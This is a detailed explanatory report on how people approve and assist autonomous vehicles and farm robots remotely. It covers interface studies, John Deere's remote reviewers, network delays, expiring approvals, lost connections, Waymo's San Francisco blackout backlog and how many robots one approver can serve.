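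The experts' complaints are more informative than the scores. Several wanted the "Progress Slowly" button refined, and one asked whether the car would creep forward and stop or travel a fixed distance. Without knowing this, an approver can't tell what they are approving. Four experts were reluctant to use the U-turn that the system suggested for the busy junction, since it would not get the car through. One of the four added that a plotted route stays fixed while the surroundings change. Three of the 14 experts worried that the view from behind the car, familiar from driving games, would make operators treat the work as a game.

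Tener and Lanir also propose a rule for when the car should refuse an answer. The operator should be able to override what they call a logical constraint, such as a shadow or a solid lane marking, but not a physical obstacle, such as a wall or a deep puddle. This rule works for walls, but it doesn't settle what to do about the dark patch, where the machine asked because it could not distinguish a shadow from a physical hazard.

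### John Deere's reviewers and the farmer's phone

John Deere's autonomous tractor splits the work of approval between the farmer and people the farmer never meets. According to John Deere (2022), the farmer brings the tractor to the field, sets it up and swipes from left to right in a phone app to start it. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) describes a similar routine for a newer model in a field the farmer has already mapped. The farmer can then leave and use the app to see live video and images and adjust settings such as speed and depth.

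Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor* (2022) describes the first model, which had six pairs of cameras and software that sorted each part of the image into ground, sky, trees, large objects or the tractor's own implement. The tractor stopped if it detected an unknown object within about 10 metres and sent its images to several people, who reviewed them independently. If they all considered the alarm false, they restarted the tractor. The process took about 23 seconds, and the farmer received a notification only if an object was really there.

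The demand for agreement makes it hard to miss a real obstacle. Suppose there are three reviewers (Deere's engineer said only that there were "multiple"), each with a detection rate of 95%, and that their errors are independent. All three would miss the same obstacle about once in 8,000 cases:

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

Requiring reviewers to agree also increases false rejections. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of harmless stops, at least one will object to about 14% of them. If 95 of every 100 stops are false alarms, the farmer would receive about 19 messages instead of 100, and roughly a quarter of those would concern a real problem.

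The calculation assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent, which is a weak assumption because they all look at the same pictures. If dust on a lens hides the obstacle in one case in 100, all three reviewers will miss it in those cases, 80 times as often as the calculation suggests. A second camera angle might reveal the obstacle, but a fourth reviewer looking at the same pictures would miss it too.

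If the obstacle is real, the farmer decides what to do about it. *John Deere Unveils Fully Autonomous Tractor* (Jensen, 2022) reports that the farmer receives a picture of the obstacle and can either have the tractor drive round it, which leaves a small part of the field untilled, or come out and move it. An interview in Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022) describes the farmer opening the phone after a notification and giving the system "permission to route around an object". A stranger can answer the reviewers' factual question from images, but the farmer has to weigh a patch of untilled soil against a trip to the field before approving a manoeuvre.

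Deere later brought this kind of review in-house by buying SparkAI, a New York startup that had people available around the clock to resolve problems for robots. Contreras (2022), in *SparkAI Addresses Artificial Intelligence Shortfalls With Human Cognition*, reported that Deere was using the service on the tractors, and Crowe (2023), in *John Deere acquires SparkAI's human-in-the-loop tech*, reported that Deere had bought the company by March 2023. Miller describes a similar arrangement after the purchase, in which a person clears a false alarm and the tractor restarts without a message to the farmer, while a real obstacle goes to the farmer for a decision.

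The 23 seconds and the rule of unanimous agreement both date from 2022. Miller says only that reviewers resolve problems "within seconds" and does not mention how many must agree. The machine has also changed since 2022. John Deere (2025) describes a system with 16 cameras on the cab roof, and Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Unveils New Autonomous Machines* reports that the second generation has a visual range of 24 metres instead of 16 and drives 40% faster. John Deere's product page still says farmers will get an alert when the tractor senses an obstacle. None of these accounts gives a new review time, so 23 seconds, though a fair figure for the early product, is only a guess for the current one.

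The tractor is also still rare. Reichenberger (2025), in *Deere Autonomy Still a Work in Progress*, quotes Deere's chief technology officer saying that the number of farms using the system "would round up to 100". Blowing debris still stops the machine, and experienced users now plan its direction of travel around the wind. Birds used to stop it too, until Deere added an image class called "floaters" and had the tractor keep going when it detected one, on the assumption that birds fly away. In effect, the tractor has advance approval to continue past any bird, and that approval relies on the software recognising birds correctly.

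Deere keeps data from each stop, with the farmer's permission, and uses it to train the software. The farmer gets a report of the stops at the end of the job, and may learn only then that strangers restarted a 40,000-pound machine on the farm several times that day.

### Approving from a phone outdoors

None of the three interface studies tested approvers outdoors with a phone. Colley and colleagues ran their study at a desk, Wolf and Diermeyer ran theirs online, and Tener and Lanir's experts viewed tablet-shaped screens in a web browser during video calls. Small screens, sunlight, gloves, interruptions and weak signals are therefore only expected to affect these checks, and neither the studies nor Deere's accounts quantify any of these effects.

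A distant object appears very small on a phone screen. If the camera has a 90-degree field of view, an object 30 centimetres wide at 24 metres, the edge of the newer tractor's range, fills about 0.6% of the picture's width. That is less than 1 millimetre on a phone picture 12 centimetres wide, compared with almost 4 millimetres on the monitor in the road works study. People hold phones closer to their eyes, which makes up for part of the difference. The app can also enlarge the area around the object, but the enlarged picture may cut out a person standing next to it. Three of Tener and Lanir's experts said the video drew so much attention that an operator could miss a warning at the edge of the screen. A phone has less room to put that warning elsewhere.

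Sunlight on a screen hides dark details, including those that distinguish a ditch from a shadow. Contreras lists sun, rain, dust and snow as things that can obscure the tractor's cameras. Low sun could therefore both cause a request and make it hard to answer. Reviewers who work indoors avoid glare on the screen but still have to deal with any glare in the camera image.

Gloves are a simpler problem. Most touchscreens respond to the electrical properties of skin, so a thick glove may not register, and a clumsy finger may hit the wrong button. Large, widely spaced buttons should help, and a swipe is harder to make by accident than a tap. Wolf and Diermeyer counted 24 misclicks among their 36 participants but attributed most of them to curiosity about the prototype, so the count is weak evidence of how often people with cold or gloved hands would misclick.

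John Deere's *Getting Started with Autonomous Tillage* says farmers can complete two tasks at once, or one person can manage several machines. A request may therefore interrupt someone who is driving a grain truck or repairing a pump. That person would have to remember which field the tractor is in before judging the picture. Deere's reviewers make these interruptions less frequent by clearing false alarms first, but they can do little about how busy or distracted the person is when the remaining alarms arrive.

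A weak signal can turn live video into a blurred still image, or delay a picture until it no longer matches the field. The approver may not notice, because an old picture of a field looks much like a new one. Wolf and Diermeyer's experts gave indicators of delay and network quality an average of 1.5 out of 2 for remote assistance. The 36 online participants rated them 1.0 and 0.9, perhaps because their prototype had no connection that could fail. Most farmers have no more training in remote operation than those participants, so a phone app should probably show the capture time on every picture even if farmers don't ask for it.

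## Delay, lost connections and late answers

A capture time on a picture tells the approver how old the scene was when it reached the screen. More time passes before the robot moves, because the person has to decide and the answer has to travel back. The age of the evidence is the whole interval, from the moment the robot's sensors recorded a scene to the moment the robot acts on an answer about it. Six delays make it up:

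age of the evidence = encoding + uplink + wait for a free approver + human decision + downlink + robot-side check

Encoding compresses video to fit through a mobile network. The uplink carries the video to the approver, and the downlink carries the answer back. The wait for a free approver adds to the age of the evidence only if the approver judges the picture that came with the request. If the screen fetches a new picture when the approver opens the request, the robot has still waited, but the evidence is fresh.

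### The delays companies reported

In letters sent in February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven companies how long a human takes, on average and at worst, to begin dealing with a vehicle's request, and how long the vehicle takes to carry out the human's input. Together, these two times would cover almost all of the total delay except the person's thinking time. The companies that gave figures mostly gave only the network delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, compiles these figures and some from later correspondence.

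| Company | Usual delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Median, one way: 150 ms for US centres, 250 ms for centres abroad | None published |
| May Mobility | "Generally" 100–140 ms from vehicle to centre | 500 ms |
| Motional | Average: 300 ms from vehicle to centre, 80 ms back | None published |
| Nuro | Average, one way: 200 ms | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
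| Tesla | None given | None given |

These figures are hard to compare. Waymo reports medians, which don't show how much longer the slower half of its messages take. Markey's office treats these medians as averages. Motional's delay is much longer in one direction, probably because video contains far more data than a short answer. Aurora declined to give a number, saying its trucks must stay safe even if nobody answers.

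Waymo and the senator's office also disagree about distance. In its letter, Waymo argues that the network path matters much more than the miles, noting that its US centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office replies that the delay to the centres abroad is two-thirds longer. Both have a point. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 miles adds only 8 milliseconds, which would be negligible among the other delays. The Philippines are up to 8,500 miles from the cars, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), and that distance adds at least 68 milliseconds each way. It could explain most of the 100-millisecond gap.

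### A five-second decision

Suppose an approver takes five seconds to look at a picture and answer, no other request is waiting, and the network delay is the same in both directions. Leaving out encoding and the robot-side check, Waymo's medians give these ages for a US centre and a centre abroad:

0.15 + 5 + 0.15 = 5.3 seconds

0.25 + 5 + 0.25 = 5.5 seconds

A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 7.4 metres in the first case and 7.7 metres in the second. Either distance is about the width of two traffic lanes, so a person standing on the kerb in the picture could be in front of the car when it moves. Sending the request abroad adds 28 centimetres to that distance, while each extra second spent deciding adds 1.4 metres. If May Mobility's worst case of 500 milliseconds applied in both directions, the picture would be 6 seconds old and the pedestrian would have walked 8.4 metres.

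The five seconds are an assumption, and few measured decision times are available. Waymo's "matter of seconds" from request to advice is the only figure from a robotaxi fleet, and as an average it doesn't show how long the slow cases take. John Deere's reviewers took 23 seconds in 2022, long enough for a person to walk 32 metres, although a field usually has few people in it. The beginners in Wolf and Diermeyer's trial needed over a minute, but they were working out a route. Waymo and Motional both track how long their staff take to handle requests, so the companies have better figures internally.

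Live video can give the approver a much more recent view than these sums suggest. An approver who studies the scene for four seconds and then glances at the video again before answering may be relying on a view only about 1.3 seconds old, with one second for the glance and 0.3 for the network. In that time the pedestrian walks less than two metres. A screen that prompts this last glance would reduce the age of the view more than any network improvement could.

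For approvals, then, the person's decision time and the queue usually matter far more than the milliseconds. A 20-second wait behind other requests, with an old picture on the screen, would bring the age to 25 seconds. (How long such waits become under heavy load depends on how many robots share an approver.)

### Where the 300-millisecond limit comes from

Much of the concern about millisecond delays comes from research on remote driving. Markey's office cites a finding that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, and adds that no research or federal standard establishes how long a delay is dangerous for remote assistance.

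The 300-millisecond figure comes from a driving-simulator study with 28 participants, included in Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023). Participants drove several courses with different delays. Their driving got worse and their workload rose as the delay grew, and the decline was already measurable at about 300 milliseconds. However, Neumeier's 2019 talk, *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, treats the same 300 milliseconds as the longest tolerable delay, with 50 for the sensors and actuators and 250 for the network. Other published limits range from about 170 to 500 milliseconds, depending on the task and the speed.

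It also matters which delays a study counts. In *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026), 25 people drove in a simulator with 100 or 300 milliseconds of added delay and with better or worse video. The equipment itself took about 413 milliseconds from camera to screen, so the total delays were roughly 500 to 700 milliseconds. These are well above the supposed limit, but the effects on driving were modest. With 300 milliseconds added and the better video, participants drove within 2 km/h of their speed under the best conditions, but the study could not establish this for the worse video.

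Keeping the same speed despite a delay may be unsafe, because a driver who sees the road later ought to slow down. During a 300-millisecond delay, a car travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h and 2.1 metres at 25 km/h. Neumeier's thesis proposes an algorithm that recommends a lower speed as the delay grows.

A remote driver is sensitive to such small delays because driving is a continuous loop. In the talk, Neumeier assumes a new steering command every 10 milliseconds. The driver sees the effect of each correction late, may turn the wheel too far in the meantime, and then has to correct that as well. An approver answers only once, while the robot is standing still or driving itself. Of the seven companies, only Tesla described letting people steer in earnest, at up to 10 mph. At that speed, a vehicle travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla's system checks the connection quality and the vehicle's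 health before it accepts a direct command.

### Answers that expire

An old answer is most dangerous when the fact behind it can change within seconds and the robot cannot detect the change. A ditch does not move, and a car can usually detect a moving pedestrian without help, but a police officer's hand signal meets both conditions if the car cannot read it. Suppose such a car asks whether an officer is letting it through, and the approver sees a wave and says yes. If the officer holds up a palm two seconds later, the car cannot tell that the approval is out of date.

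One remedy is to make each approval expire after a short time. The robot numbers each request and notes on its own clock when it took the picture. The answer comes back with the same number, and the robot discards it if too much time has passed. Because the robot does all the timing, its clock does not have to match the one on the approver's phone. The robot should start counting when its sensors record the scene, because an answer can already be out of date when the approver presses the button.

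Of the seven companies, only May Mobility mentions such a rule. Its letter says the system has controls to prevent "the execution of expired or unauthorized commands". The sentence comes from a passage on cybersecurity, where the usual concern is an attacker who records a genuine command and sends it again later. The same controls would also stop a genuine answer that arrived too late, but May Mobility doesn't say how long a command remains valid.

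It is difficult to choose how long an answer should stay valid. If the nearest pedestrian is 10 metres from the robot's path, an adult walking would reach it in about seven seconds, but a child running at 4 metres a second would take only 2.5. A 2.5-second limit would reject nearly every answer from an approver who needs five seconds to decide, and each rejection would make the robot ask again while it blocked the lane. Expiry works better against slower changes, or against an answer that a failed network delivers a minute late.

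### A fresh look before moving

The case of the running child needs a different remedy. The robot can check for itself immediately before it moves, as Motional's and Waymo's cars do. For anything the robot can detect by itself, the evidence is then a fraction of a second old instead of several seconds. The check doesn't help with the officer's palm, because the robot can't detect that by itself.

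A robot could reduce that problem by comparing its current view with the image the approver reviewed. Even if it could not interpret a raised palm, it could detect that the officer had moved and ask again. The comparison would have to ignore changes such as passing clouds and swaying branches, or the robot would keep asking for approval instead of setting off.

### Approving conditions instead of moments

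An approver can also give an answer that stays valid for longer than "go now", such as "pass the parked lorry when the oncoming lane is clear for 60 metres". This leaves the timing to the robot, which can watch the lane continuously without the network. The approver supplies the longer-lasting judgment that the lorry is parked and not about to move off.

Waymo's car that held back for a cyclist behaved somewhat like this. It kept the agent's suggested route but waited before taking it. According to Waymo's letter, once the road had cleared, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did. The second proposal suggests that the agent was still following the manoeuvre after making the first.

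Conditions work only if the robot can test them, which rules out ones like "when the officer looks relaxed". The approver also needs to specify which events cancel the permission. For example, if the lorry's brake lights go out and it starts to roll, the judgment that it was parked no longer holds, and the permission should lapse even though the oncoming lane is clear. Writing all this out for each request would take an approver too long, so a designer would have to build the common conditions and the events that cancel them into ready-made answers.

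### Plans approved in advance

People approve whole plans when the delay is very long. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, depending on the planets' positions. A rover that stopped for approval at every rock would wait about 6 to 44 minutes each time, even if someone replied at once. Its controllers therefore usually review the latest pictures, agree on a set of activities for the next Martian day and send the whole set at once. The rover's software steers around individual rocks and stops the rover if it reaches a limit the controllers have set, such as a maximum tilt.

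Underwater vehicles face a similar problem at much shorter range, because radio barely penetrates seawater. A vehicle without a cable has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in water. At a range of 3 kilometres the round trip takes four seconds, which is tolerable, but the link carries far too little data for live video. Such a vehicle typically dives with an approved route, depth limits and a rule for when to abort the mission and surface.

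The acceptable age of the evidence behind a robot's plan depends on how fast the scene changes. A rover's evidence may be many hours old, far older than a robotaxi company would accept, but it remains useful because the rocks have not moved. Similarly, a tillage route through a fenced field can wait overnight for approval, unlike a route through a school car park.

Like a fixed list of actions that need permission, a plan approved in advance covers only what its writers foresaw. The approver also judges a map and a set of limits without seeing the situation the robot will face when it acts. It may be most useful to check what the robot will do at each stage if it has to abandon the rest of the plan, because by then nobody may be able to reach it.

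### When the link fails

A connection can fail at three different points in an approval, and each causes its own problem. If it fails before anyone has answered, the robot should treat the silence as a refusal. Motional's cars carry out a manoeuvre to reach a minimal risk condition, while Waymo's can keep driving until they find an appropriate place to pull over. When the fault is at one of Waymo's centres, its system automatically passes the work to another. (In some places the law requires the vehicle to stop safely if the link fails.)

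If the link fails after the approver has answered but before the robot has received the answer, the approver may assume the robot has acted on it and turn to another request. The screen therefore needs to distinguish an answer that has been sent from one that the robot has received and acted on. The answer's expiry time also matters, because the robot may still receive the answer when the connection returns.

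The worst time to lose the connection is in the middle of a manoeuvre. A car that loses its link while passing a parked lorry may be in the oncoming lane, where it should not stop. It should start to pass only if it can finish or retreat without remote help.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem using the example of a car that reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions its software was designed for. The car calls a remote operator, who guides it through. If the connection fails on the way, the operator cannot stop the car safely, and neither can the software, because it was not designed for these conditions. The car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind.

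More antennas and backup networks make connection problems less likely, but Brettin and colleagues point out that the carmaker controls neither the phone masts nor the number of people using them. They conclude that the safety case cannot depend on the connection, and propose allowing remote operation only where the vehicle can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre without the operator, using a system built solely for that purpose.

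This would rule out some of the places where remote help is most useful. The separate system must also understand the roadworks well enough to choose a stopping place, although that is easier than driving through them. The argument applies most strongly to remote driving. If an approver tells a car that the object ahead is an empty bag, the car returns to conditions its software can handle, so losing the link afterwards does little harm. Approvals that send a robot somewhere its software does not understand have the same weakness as remote driving.

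### Why braking in a straight line can be unsafe

The simplest response to a lost link is to brake in the lane. In earlier work, some of the same researchers simulated a remotely driven car doing this on an urban road with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that the method can be unsafe. Brettin and colleagues quote guidance from the British standards body that stopping in a straight line is "unlikely to be a low-risk manoeuvre in ...".

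A rough calculation with assumed values shows the difficulty. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 12 metres. A driver behind at the same speed, who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, needs 37 metres. The cars collide unless they were at least 25 metres apart when the first began to brake. If the first car brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, a gap of about 7 metres is enough, but that car then needs 32 metres of clear road ahead.

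One answer to the second half of this trade-off is the free corridor, which Brettin and colleagues credit to earlier researchers. A remotely driven car always keeps enough clear road ahead to brake to a stop if the link fails. This protects whatever is in front of the car, but it gives less protection to the driver behind and doesn't help once the car has stopped in a bad place.

Brettin and colleagues distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state, because a car may have reduced its risk as far as it can and still pose an unacceptable risk. They also argue that a manoeuvre that ignores the surroundings should not be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end well.

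### When a stopped robot is the hazard

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of driverless vehicles that caused trouble by stopping. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked its narrow streets. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several pulled over as a precaution and partly obstructed traffic, including on a ramp. In 2025 a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine. Tandon and colleagues argue that a policy of stopping when in doubt assumes that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary vehicle, which emergency crews often can't.

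Their collection shows several ways a stop can go wrong, but not how often this happens. It doesn't count the stops that caused no trouble or the crashes that stopping prevented.

The best-documented recent case happened in Austin early on a Sunday morning in March 2026, after a mass shooting. A Waymo robotaxi picking up a passenger nearby tried to make a U-turn and stopped sideways across the road, with an ambulance behind it. A bystander's video, nearly two minutes long, recorded people pleading with the car to move. According to Axios's reconstruction, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to reach Waymo's specialists. He was able to get in about 30 seconds later, then took almost a minute, while in contact with Waymo, to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into a parking garage.

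Waymo said the incident lasted less than three minutes. The ambulance took another route, and police said there were no serious consequences. A policy analyst at Consumer Reports nevertheless called the incident "an unacceptable operational failure". The car also took up a police officer's time at the scene of a mass shooting.

Axios does not report a connection failure. It says the car "got stuck thinking" because it was trying to do two things at once. A one-way delay of 150 milliseconds is less than a thousandth of three minutes, so a faster network would not have cleared the road noticeably sooner. The three minutes were spent getting a human into a position to move the car. Remote assistance at Waymo starts with a request from the vehicle, but here the people who most urgently needed the car to move were outside it. The officer could get help through the code on the car's side, but this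 was slow.

Remote help can also free a vehicle that has stopped in a bad place. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), held by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes an empty Zoox robotaxi that met heavy smoke on June 20, 2026. The smoke hid an active fire scene that crews had not yet marked off with cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. One of Zoox's remote staff then guided it as it reversed, and the firefighters placed cones across two of the three lanes. If the link had failed at that point, the car would have had to find its own way back through the smoke or stay in the firefighters' way.

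## How many robots one approver can serve

How long a request waits for a free approver depends on how many robots share each approver, how often the robots send requests and how long each answer takes. Companies have a reason to assign more robots to each approver, because doing so lowers the fleet's labour cost.

### The fan-out estimate

The usual first estimate of the limit is called fan-out, the number of robots one person can run at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it. They compare this with the time each interaction takes:

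fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a car drives for 10 minutes between requests and each answer takes 30 seconds, the fan-out is 10 ÷ 0.5 + 1 = 21. The approver can answer 20 other cars before the first one sends its next request.

A higher fan-out is not always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot has a longer neglect time because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. They also warn that each interaction takes more effort as the number of robots rises, so the two times in the formula are not fixed.

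Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, divide an interaction into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, solving the problem and entering the command. Choosing takes more effort as the number of robots grows, and understanding takes more as their situations become more varied. Software that sends each request to a free approver removes most of the choosing, but the approver still has to understand a new street each time.

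Olsen and Wood tested the idea on simulated robots searching for targets among trees and rocks. They first measured neglect time by leaving a robot alone until it reached its goal or got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people would leave a robot alone in practice, because users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends coming and didn't trust the robots to sort out small problems. A company that tests its robots without approvers could overestimate neglect time in the same way.

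### When requests coincide

The formula also assumes that robots take turns. With 21 cars per approver, each car must stop exactly when the approver finishes with the previous one. If driving times and answer times instead vary randomly around the same averages, the approver is idle about 13% of the time, yet the average request waits 1.6 minutes, about three times as long as it takes to answer. This calculation assumes that both times follow exponential distributions, a standard assumption in queueing theory.

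Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A one-minute wait lowers the estimate for the cars from 21 to about 7.7. Cummings and Mitchell count the time a robot waits because the operator is busy with another robot or hasn't noticed that this one needs help. They present even the corrected figure as an upper limit and cite earlier findings that people perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time.

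### One pilot and several drones

Aviation rules have set legal limits on this ratio. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2016 rules for small drones limited each pilot to one aircraft at a time unless the agency granted a waiver. In 2025 the agency proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would allow one person to oversee several highly automated aircraft.

Experiments have not established a single safe number of robots per approver. According to Cummings and Mitchell, one operator in earlier simulations could control anywhere from 1 to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated they were. In their own simulator, an operator supervised four drones sent to attack air defences. The drones flew planned routes by themselves, and the operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire.

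Cummings and Mitchell found that including waiting times cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%. The largest cause was operators failing to notice that a drone needed attention. The prediction still fell by 36% in a highly automated version where operators handled only exceptions.

These percentages come from a military simulation that gave the operator much more to do than a parcel flight would, so they can't be converted into a number of delivery drones per pilot. But the loss has a more general cause, which is that some faults produce no alert and each drone added to the screen leaves the pilot less time to spot them.

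### Waymo's ratio as a queue

Waymo has published one of the few staffing figures for a robotaxi fleet. As of February 17, 2026, it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. The number of agents needed depends on how often the cars request help, which Waymo has not published, so the ratio can't show whether 70 are enough.

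The example assumes that all 70 agents form one shared pool, every vehicle is in service, each request takes an agent 30 seconds, and a waiting vehicle sends no new request. Each agent can then answer 120 requests an hour, and the pool can answer 8,400.

| Driving time between requests | Answers per hour | Average wait for an agent | Vehicles driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 2,975 | Almost none | 2,975 |
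| 30 minutes | 5,900 | Almost none | 2,950 |
| 20 minutes | 8,400 | 0.9 minutes | 2,800 |
| 10 minutes | 8,400 | 10.9 minutes | 1,400 |
| 5 minutes | 8,400 | 15.9 minutes | 700 |

At roughly one request per vehicle-hour, about 25 of the 70 agents are busy at any moment, and a car hardly ever has to wait. When cars ask after every 10 minutes of driving, the agents can't keep up. They give 140 answers a minute, so they need 21.4 minutes to get through 3,000 cars. Each car spends 10 of those minutes driving and half a minute getting its answer, and waits for the rest:

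21.4 − 10 − 0.5 = 10.9 minutes

About 1,600 cars, slightly more than half the fleet, are then stopped. The queue stops growing only because waiting cars send no new requests.

The change from no wait to a long one is abrupt. At 30 minutes between requests, the agents are already busy 70% of the time, the level at which Cummings and Mitchell would expect their performance to suffer. Waits are still short at that point, so a company that tracked only its average response time would get little warning of long ones.

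The assumptions overstate demand, because some vehicles are always charging or under repair. They also overstate the number of agents available for quick questions, because the 70 agents include Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles complex tasks such as coordinating with emergency services. The result is most sensitive to the answer time. If an answer took 15 seconds instead of 30, the wait with 10 minutes between requests would fall from 10.9 minutes to about half a minute.

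### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe and appropriate to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published days later, reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that the outage caused "a concentrated spike" in confirmation requests and a backlog.

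Waymo (2026) gave a timeline in a filing to its regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission. The first traffic signals failed around noon. At about 5 pm, requests began to far exceed their usual volume, and response times grew. Some cars waited for an answer at junctions where the signals were out, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and stepped up efforts to park cars or send them back to its depots. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

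Waymo's cars usually resolve a question before an agent replies, which shortens the queue. But Waymo had designed the cars to wait for an answer when they asked for confirmation at a junction where the traffic lights were out.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96% of them, the car then continued by itself, and in the rest it needed manual retrieval. Waymo cautioned that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. Since 829 vehicles operated in the area, some stopped more than once. Several accounts, including one from SFCTA, the county transportation authority, misreported the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

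According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reported that a city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline for first responders. The Voice of San Francisco reported that the head of the city's emergency department told a hearing in March that her staff had called the hotline 31 times. She also said the trouble began "almost immediately", but Waymo wrote that its cars had no notable problems in the first hours.

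In Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), experts initially suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection, and CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* later gave the loss of 5G as the cause. Some cars may well have lost contact, but a car without a connection cannot add a request to a queue, so lost connections don't explain the surge in requests that Waymo described.

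Waymo's account also leaves unclear why its agents were so busy. If the cars had asked for confirmation at every one of 7,000 dark signals, and half of those requests had come within a single hour, the 3,500 requests would have used only about 42% of the pool's capacity in the worked example. Either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds or other work took up the agents' time. Longer answers are plausible at a crowded junction without lights, and at three minutes each, 70 agents could give only 1,400 an hour. Cars stuck in the surrounding traffic may also have sent other kinds of requests.

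Poor handling of the queue could have made things worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the industry lacks good systems for sorting and assigning requests when they exceed capacity, though he stressed that he was speculating. Delays can then grow beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so answering one car's request might achieve nothing until another had moved. Koopman, quoted by Fortune (2025), called the event an "operational management failure" and said it did not appear to be a software failure in the cars.

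The ratio of vehicles to agents can't predict such an event, because it is an average based on requests arriving independently. Suppose 800 cars all send a request at the same moment and 70 agents take 30 seconds to answer each one. The last cars wait five and a half minutes for an agent, and 520 cars stand for more than two minutes in total. Yet 800 requests are less than a tenth of what the same agents could answer in an hour. Anything that affects many robots at once can cause this, such as a blackout, a software fault, a parade or the first snow of winter.

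Waymo added an alert that tells staff when requests about dead signals rise suddenly. It also now lets staff mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars context so they send fewer requests. At the March hearing, the company described more training for hotline staff and a triage system. It also said it had improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents, but would not say how many people it had added.

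ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) later reported gridlock involving Waymo cars during the Fourth of July celebrations, after which the mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies. Holiday crowds and closed streets can trap cars even without a backlog of requests, so this gridlock may not have had the same cause as December's.

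### Deciding which robot to help first

When requests outnumber approvers, the simplest rule is first come, first served, but it treats a car parked safely at the kerb the same as one blocking an ambulance. A better rule accounts for how much harm each minute of waiting does and how long the answer will take.

For example, one car's delay costs $6 a minute and its problem takes two minutes to solve. Another's delay costs $4 a minute but needs only 30 seconds. Helping the more costly car first leads to a total loss of $22, and helping the other first leads to $17:

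2 × $6 + 2.5 × $4 = $22

0.5 × $4 + 2.5 × $6 = $17

The approver should divide each request's loss per minute of waiting by the time needed to answer it, and start with the request that has the highest result. This rule dates from the 1950s. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), a study of software agents that put questions to a busy person, applies it to the case where all answers take equally long and only the person can supply them. The person then answers the agents in order of importance.

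The rule is harder to apply outdoors. A robot must estimate how much harm its delay is doing, and a car that cannot detect the ambulance behind it will give its request too low a priority. The order must also account for cars that block one another. A low-priority request may wait indefinitely while more urgent ones keep arriving, unless its priority rises with time.

In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) study a similar problem for robots that learn from the people who help them. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority score and sends a free supervisor to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping. The supervisor stays for a minimum time, which prevents rapid switching. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even when supervisors are free.

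Hoque and colleagues' scoring rule gives first priority to robots that have failed and need a reset, then to robots that are uncertain, then to robots at risk of failing. They compared it with four other rules, including random assignment, on 100 simulated robots that walked or handled a cube. They also tried it on four real robot arms with two remote supervisors. The new rule achieved up to 8.8 times as much fleet performance per unit of human effort as the alternatives.

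This shows that which robots people help can matter a great deal, but the measure rewards output and learning, not road safety. At first, the rule leaves failed robots idle so that people can teach the others. A simulated robot that has fallen over can wait, unlike a taxi stuck across a junction. The model also assumes that all supervisors are equally skilled and leaves out the time a person needs to understand a new scene, which Olsen and Wood considered an important part of the work.

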